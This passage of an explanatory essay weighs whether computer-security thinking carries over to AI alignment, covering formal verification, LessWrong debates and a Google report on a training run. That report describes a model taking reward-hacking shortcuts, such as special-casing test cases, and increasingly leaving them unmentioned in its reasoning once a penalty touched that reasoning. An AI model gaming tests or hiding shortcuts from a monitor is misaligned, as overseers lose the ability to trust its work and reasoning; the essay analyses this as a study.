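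Coral does not think every product needs such care. If a product handles no money, holds no valuable data and cannot injure anyone, fixing bugs as they turn up is probably a better use of limited resources. By that standard, Uncle Milton was right not to change the ant card.

### Proofs about every input

Testing can't show that no input makes a system misbehave when there are 10^2,400 possible inputs, but a mathematical proof can cover all of them at once. Such proofs used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a company called Theorem, and Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

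*Pre-QED* (2026) explains the method, which starts from existing fuzz tests. These are small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any of them crash it. Theorem has mathematical descriptions of a RISC-V processor and of how Linux runs a program. Software combines these with the compiled test to produce a precise statement that the test passes on every input. Claude then writes a proof, and the core of a proof checker called Rocq verifies it, so nobody has to assume that Claude reasoned correctly.

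According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 tests and any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, compared with about 2,400 for Coral's kilobyte. If the descriptions of the processor and of Linux are accurate, an attacker will find no such input that crashes these tests.

The proofs apply only to programs that do one thing at a time with a fixed amount of memory, and only to code compiled for RISC-V, not for the Intel and Arm chips in most computers and phones. They rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks, but not other bugs. *Pre-QED* adds that each proof covers only one way of using a library, and can hold even if the library has bugs. The researchers have written broader tests for 29 libraries, meant to cover every legal use, and have invited others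 to prove them.

A correct proof can also miss an attack that nobody thought to rule out. On the Arbital page, an imaginary builder locks a computer in a fortress and proves that its program replies only "Yep" to the right password and "Nope" to any other. The password has 20 random characters, which gives about 4 × 10^39 possibilities if each is one of the 95 on a standard keyboard. But the proof doesn't cover how long the replies take. The program compares a guess with the password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake, so a "Nope" takes very slightly longer when the guess begins correctly. An attacker who times the replies can find the first character, then the second, and so on, with at most 1,900 different guesses, each repeated many times to average out network delays.

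Another gap is logic bugs, which Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how software should work. The paper notes that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The ant card has a similar flaw, since the company can misdirect ants while processing every order as planned. One of Felten's readers compared misdirected ants to a software bug, but said they probably wouldn't crash the real world.

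## Does attacker thinking carry over to AI alignment?

*Security Mindset* (2022) is a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety. It describes the mindset as a habit of always looking for exploits, and quotes the ant story near the start. It then draws on Yudkowsky's dialogue to argue that spotting flaws is not enough, because a designer could go on finding and patching them forever. A secure system needs an argument that it is secure. That argument should rest on as few assumptions as possible, each of them very certain, and its conclusion should guarantee something worth having.

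The number of assumptions matters because doubts add up. If ten independent assumptions each have a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 60%. With three, it is 86%. The last requirement rules out arguments that are sound but useless. For example, Uncle Milton could be certain that it mails ants only to addresses written on its cards, but this would protect nobody because a customer can write anyone's address on a card.

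According to the entry, building such an argument takes a different mindset from finding holes. Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that these are separate skills, and others doubted that either helps much with AI.

### One skill or two

John Maxwell, who had recently taken a computer security class, objected in the comments on *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He suspected that ordinary paranoia shades gradually into what Yudkowsky calls deep security. He also worried that the dialogue would discourage learners by treating the deeper skill as something a person either has or lacks. If the skill were all-or-nothing, one might expect the exam scores in his class to form two clusters, but they formed only one.

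The scores are weak evidence because an exam on course material may not measure the deeper skill, and if one student in fifty had it, a single high mark would not form a second cluster. The dialogue is also less fatalistic than Maxwell suggests. Coral compares the skill to programming, which some children pick up at five and some adults struggle with at 25, but adds that even the gifted child gets far better with practice. But Maxwell is right that Yudkowsky offers little evidence of a special talent.

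Other comments give better reasons to think that depth comes in degrees. A former security consultant called daozaich criticized the way websites use password hashing, Coral's main example of a deep solution. On an ordinary website, the browser sends the password itself to the server, which then hashes it. A bug that leaks the server's memory can expose the password before it is hashed, and a fake login page can collect it.

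Daozaich sketched a protocol in which the browser proves it has the password without sending it. With hashing alone, a designer still has to assume that nobody can read the server's memory. The protocol removes that assumption, but it requires browsers to have a password form that no website can imitate. Daozaich complained that nobody used the proper solution cryptographers had already worked out.

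Coral had also mocked the idea of hiding seven keys on one disk. A reader called niconiconi pointed out that cryptographers do split keys. Shamir's secret sharing divides a key into pieces for different people to guard, so a thief has to compromise most or all of them. Extra locks can therefore be a deep defence if breaking one doesn't help to break the next.

Readers also disagreed about how hard the donotreply.com problem was to foresee. Alex Mennen thought it was fairly straightforward and that failing to foresee it was a lapse of ordinary paranoia. Stuart Armstrong replied that most things are obvious in retrospect, and that such a widespread failure must have been harder to foresee than it now seems. But the case can't show how hard the flaw was to spot because, as another reader noted, the domain would still have received a lot of email if only 0.01% of the people who could make the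 mistake had made it.

Maxwell's experience suggests that the distinction may not matter much for ordinary software. One of his employers hired expensive consultants after a data breach but never took one of the most basic steps that would have kept the flaw from recurring. Another had a security team, but an engineer used the standard function for printing text on a web page instead of the one that makes users' text safe. Searching the code for the standard function would have caught the mistake. Maxwell concluded that most organizations lack even ordinary paranoia, because nobody gets promoted for quietly preventing an attack.

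### Training without an attacker

In a March 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope asked why lessons from computer security should apply to AI. He argued that most fields are unlike security, and that people would not find the security mindset so counterintuitive if it were useful in many of them. One of his examples was child-rearing. He thought that a parenting book on how to prove your children will have exactly the goals you intend would be terrible, and that children are the only powerful general intelligences whose values people have experience in shaping.

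Pope also argued that AI training has no adversary. Attackers learn what gets past a defence, so one that stops 99% of new attacks will soon stop almost none. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time will keep doing so, because nothing in the training process is looking for ways to defeat it.

He accepted that users attack finished systems, for example with prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. But he did not think an AI had to resist every such attack to count as aligned. Extreme pain or starvation could make any decent person act badly, and what matters is whether the person tries to avoid such situations.

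One reader replied that security differs from ordinary engineering because the system is "thinking back", and that thinking is the whole point of AI. The reader concluded that anyone with an alignment proposal should ask what happens when the AI thinks about it. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would think back and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he argued that this AI does not exist while researchers are choosing how to train it, so it cannot interfere with their choice, and he thought they should aim not to create it.

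The reader accepted that training is not hostile, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well. Whether the search finds a safe program depends on what the designers score and which examples they use. The reader thought that most choices would produce a misaligned AI, and that designers therefore need the security mindset to choose well. Pope was more hopeful, because large models trained on a lot of text had become much better at inferring what people want from limited instructions. Both sides agree that a misaligned AI would be an adversary and that the training process is not. They disagree about how easily training produces such an AI, and they can't resolve that by comparing alignment with computer security.

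Pope's 99% is also less reassuring if developers train many models. If each run independently has a 1% chance of failing, at least one failure is more likely than not after 69 runs. This is a minor problem if the developers can recognise and discard the bad model, but a serious one if they can't and the model can do irreversible harm.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, returned to the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They wrote that building a superhuman AI involves some of the same difficulties as computer security, space probes and nuclear reactors. In security, a defence that works in almost every case can fail once someone clever looks for the exceptions. Pope's earlier reply applies here too, because a superhuman AI would look for exceptions only if its training had given it a reason to.

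### Demonstrated and imagined failures

A few days before Pope's post, lc (2023), a LessWrong user who knew the security industry, criticized the way people argue about AI risk. *POC || GTFO culture as partial antidote to alignment wordcelism* recommends a rule that hackers use among themselves, under which people who say that a flaw exists get no credit until they have made something fail. "POC" stands for proof of concept, and "GTFO" is a rude way of telling someone to leave.

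The rule is meant to correct a bias toward pessimism. Someone who lists everything that could go wrong seems prescient when half of it happens, and people forget the other half. Inexperienced attackers also think too many of their own ideas would work, because they don't know what the defenders have already done. lc compares them to chess players who are "seeing ghosts", or defending against attacks that don't exist.

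Schneier's remark about the ants would earn no credit under this rule, since he does not report sending ants to anyone. Slashdot readers had demonstrated the same kind of flaw years earlier by signing Alan Ralsky up for thousands of catalogs.

In lc's main example, a security researcher warns the programmer of fingerd, a real network program from the 1980s, that an overly long message might overwrite the program's code. The researcher once heard someone describe such attacks at a party. The programmer makes the code impossible to overwrite, but years later most of the internet goes down. The researcher was right that long messages were dangerous but wrong about how, so they had defended the wrong part of memory.

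In a second version, the programmer asks for a proof of concept. The researcher spends eight weeks on one and discovers that a long message can instead change which code the program runs next, making it run instructions hidden in the message. They agree to stop the computer from running anything stored in that part of memory. The internet still goes down, because another attacker misuses code that the computer is allowed to run. lc says neither character has the security mindset in the first version, because they should have changed the programming language or the tools to make such memory errors impossible. The demonstration gave them a correct picture of one attack but didn't lead them to a deep solution.

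Elspood (2022), a security professional with more than 20 years of experience attacking and defending software, argues in the post *Security Mindset* for imagining failures in advance. Elspood used to ask developers to write three "abuser stories" for every new feature, such as what happens if someone tries to pay minus $100. This turns the thinking that Schneier applied to the ant card into a routine. Elspood thinks researchers have to imagine the failures of advanced AI because the first real one could kill everyone.

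Yet one of elspood's best examples depends on repeated demonstrations. In annual tests of one organization's website, elspood kept finding the same flaw, which let an attacker plant code in a web page. Each time, the organization added a filter against the latest attack. The proper fix was to make the site encode users' text when displaying it, so browsers would never treat it as code. Elspood says the software industry needed many examples before it understood this, and doubts that alignment researchers will get as many. A reader objected that a few people had known the fix from the start. Elspood replied that even the small security community had been slow to spread the knowledge.

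The post is less convincing about AI than about software. Elspood cannot describe the events that would lead to disaster and relies on an intuition formed by watching software fail, which is the sort of evidence lc wants people to distrust. In the discussion of the post's section *Assurance Requires Formal Proofs, Which Are Provably Impossible*, elspood also called alignment "an oblique or orthogonal problem in many ways" and could imagine people solving it before software security.

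In the same discussion, a reader corrected the section's title. The halting problem is a theorem that no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop. Elspood had thought this made a certain standard of proof unattainable. The reader answered that a checker can reply "secure", "insecure" or "uncertain", and programmers can rewrite the uncertain programs until the checker accepts them. Elspood agreed. The proofs that Claude wrote for 123 software libraries in 2026 support the reader's point, although it is much easier to state formally that a program never crashes than that an AI pursues what its makers intend.

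One participant in that discussion saw a bias opposite to the one lc described. They had offered $1,000 to anyone who could change their mind, and nobody had taken up the offer. They suspected that people who break alignment proposals get too little credit, since solving alignment would make someone famous while finding a fault mostly annoys the author. The two complaints are compatible, because a vague warning is easy to make and a detailed criticism takes work. Elspood suggested paying bounties for flaws in alignment proposals, which would reward detailed criticism. But if the critics run out of ideas, the builders may wrongly conclude that their design is safe.

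Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of "security mindset". Pope took it to mean that intuitions from computer security are good predictors of how hard or valuable alignment research will be. One commenter objected that Schneier's essay starts with a company selling ant farms, which has nothing to do with software, and that the mindset is the habit of thinking about how things can fail. Another critic of Yudkowsky said the real security mindset is demanding a proof of concept. A reader answered that this is only a norm for deciding whom to believe. Arne Padmos had already doubted that the phrase names a single attitude.

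Schneier's definition of attacker thinking isn't limited to software, so under it the differences between AI and ordinary software don't matter much. Pope's point about the missing adversary still matters, because the definition includes thinking like an attacker.

It also matters who is making the claim. Another reader pointed out that if someone says a program contains a particular flaw, the programmer can reasonably ask to see it. But if the programmer claims that the program almost certainly has no flaws, others can doubt this without finding one, because so many similar claims have turned out to be false. A sceptic replied that AI has no such record of failures.

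A good argument can sometimes take the place of a record. Cryptographers were holding conferences on defences against quantum computers by 2006, when the best such machine had only factored 15 into 3 and 5. They knew from a mathematical result, Shor's algorithm, that a large enough quantum computer would break widely used codes, so their warning depended mainly on the assumption that someone could build one.

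### An accidental penalty at Google

In October 2026, Google described an AI training failure that involved no attacker. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working toward an answer. A shortcut, or reward hack, earns a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might write one that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

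Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

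The model probably still mentioned most of its shortcuts but used fewer of the words that Google was counting, so the 61% should not be read as a fall in the number of shortcuts it discussed openly. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, from 100 to 126, the number it left unmentioned would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

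Training can produce this result simply by making high-scoring attempts more likely. Suppose an attempt scores one point for passing the tests but loses it if the grader notices a shortcut. The grader notices 90% of shortcuts mentioned in the model's reasoning, but only 30% of the others. A shortcut that passes the tests then scores 0.1 on average if the model mentions it and 0.7 if it doesn't. An honest attempt that passes half the time scores 0.5. With these invented numbers, training favours unmentioned shortcuts over both alternatives, even though the penalty was meant to discourage all shortcuts. This fits Coral's point that optimization matters more than the adversary.

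A comparable run supports this explanation. Google hid the reasoning so that it no longer affected the penalty, and the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The two runs may differ in other ways, so the comparison is good evidence but not conclusive. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Rather like the filters on the website that elspood tested, the accidental penalty acted on a visible sign of the problem and left the cause in place.

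These figures don't show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Training would strengthen unmentioned shortcuts even if the model had no idea that a grader existed, just as natural selection can camouflage a moth that has no plan to fool birds. The model may also have written less about its methods without trying to hide them. Evidence of intent would have to show that the model concealed its shortcuts for a purpose. For example, it might mention them when it believed that nobody would penalize it.

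Pope was too quick to conclude that people who train AI have little to learn from security, though he was right that a training process is not an enemy. Nothing in the case requires an AI that reasons about how to defeat its training. Someone used to attacker thinking would have asked how a model could avoid the penalty while still taking shortcuts, and an obvious answer is to not mention them.

The case also meets lc's demand for a proof of concept. When asked which demonstrations would be most useful for alignment, lc ranked failures in real consumer products first, failures that researchers produce with standard tools second, and failures under specially arranged conditions third. Google's run belongs somewhere between the first two, because nobody set out to produce the failure but the model was never part of a product.
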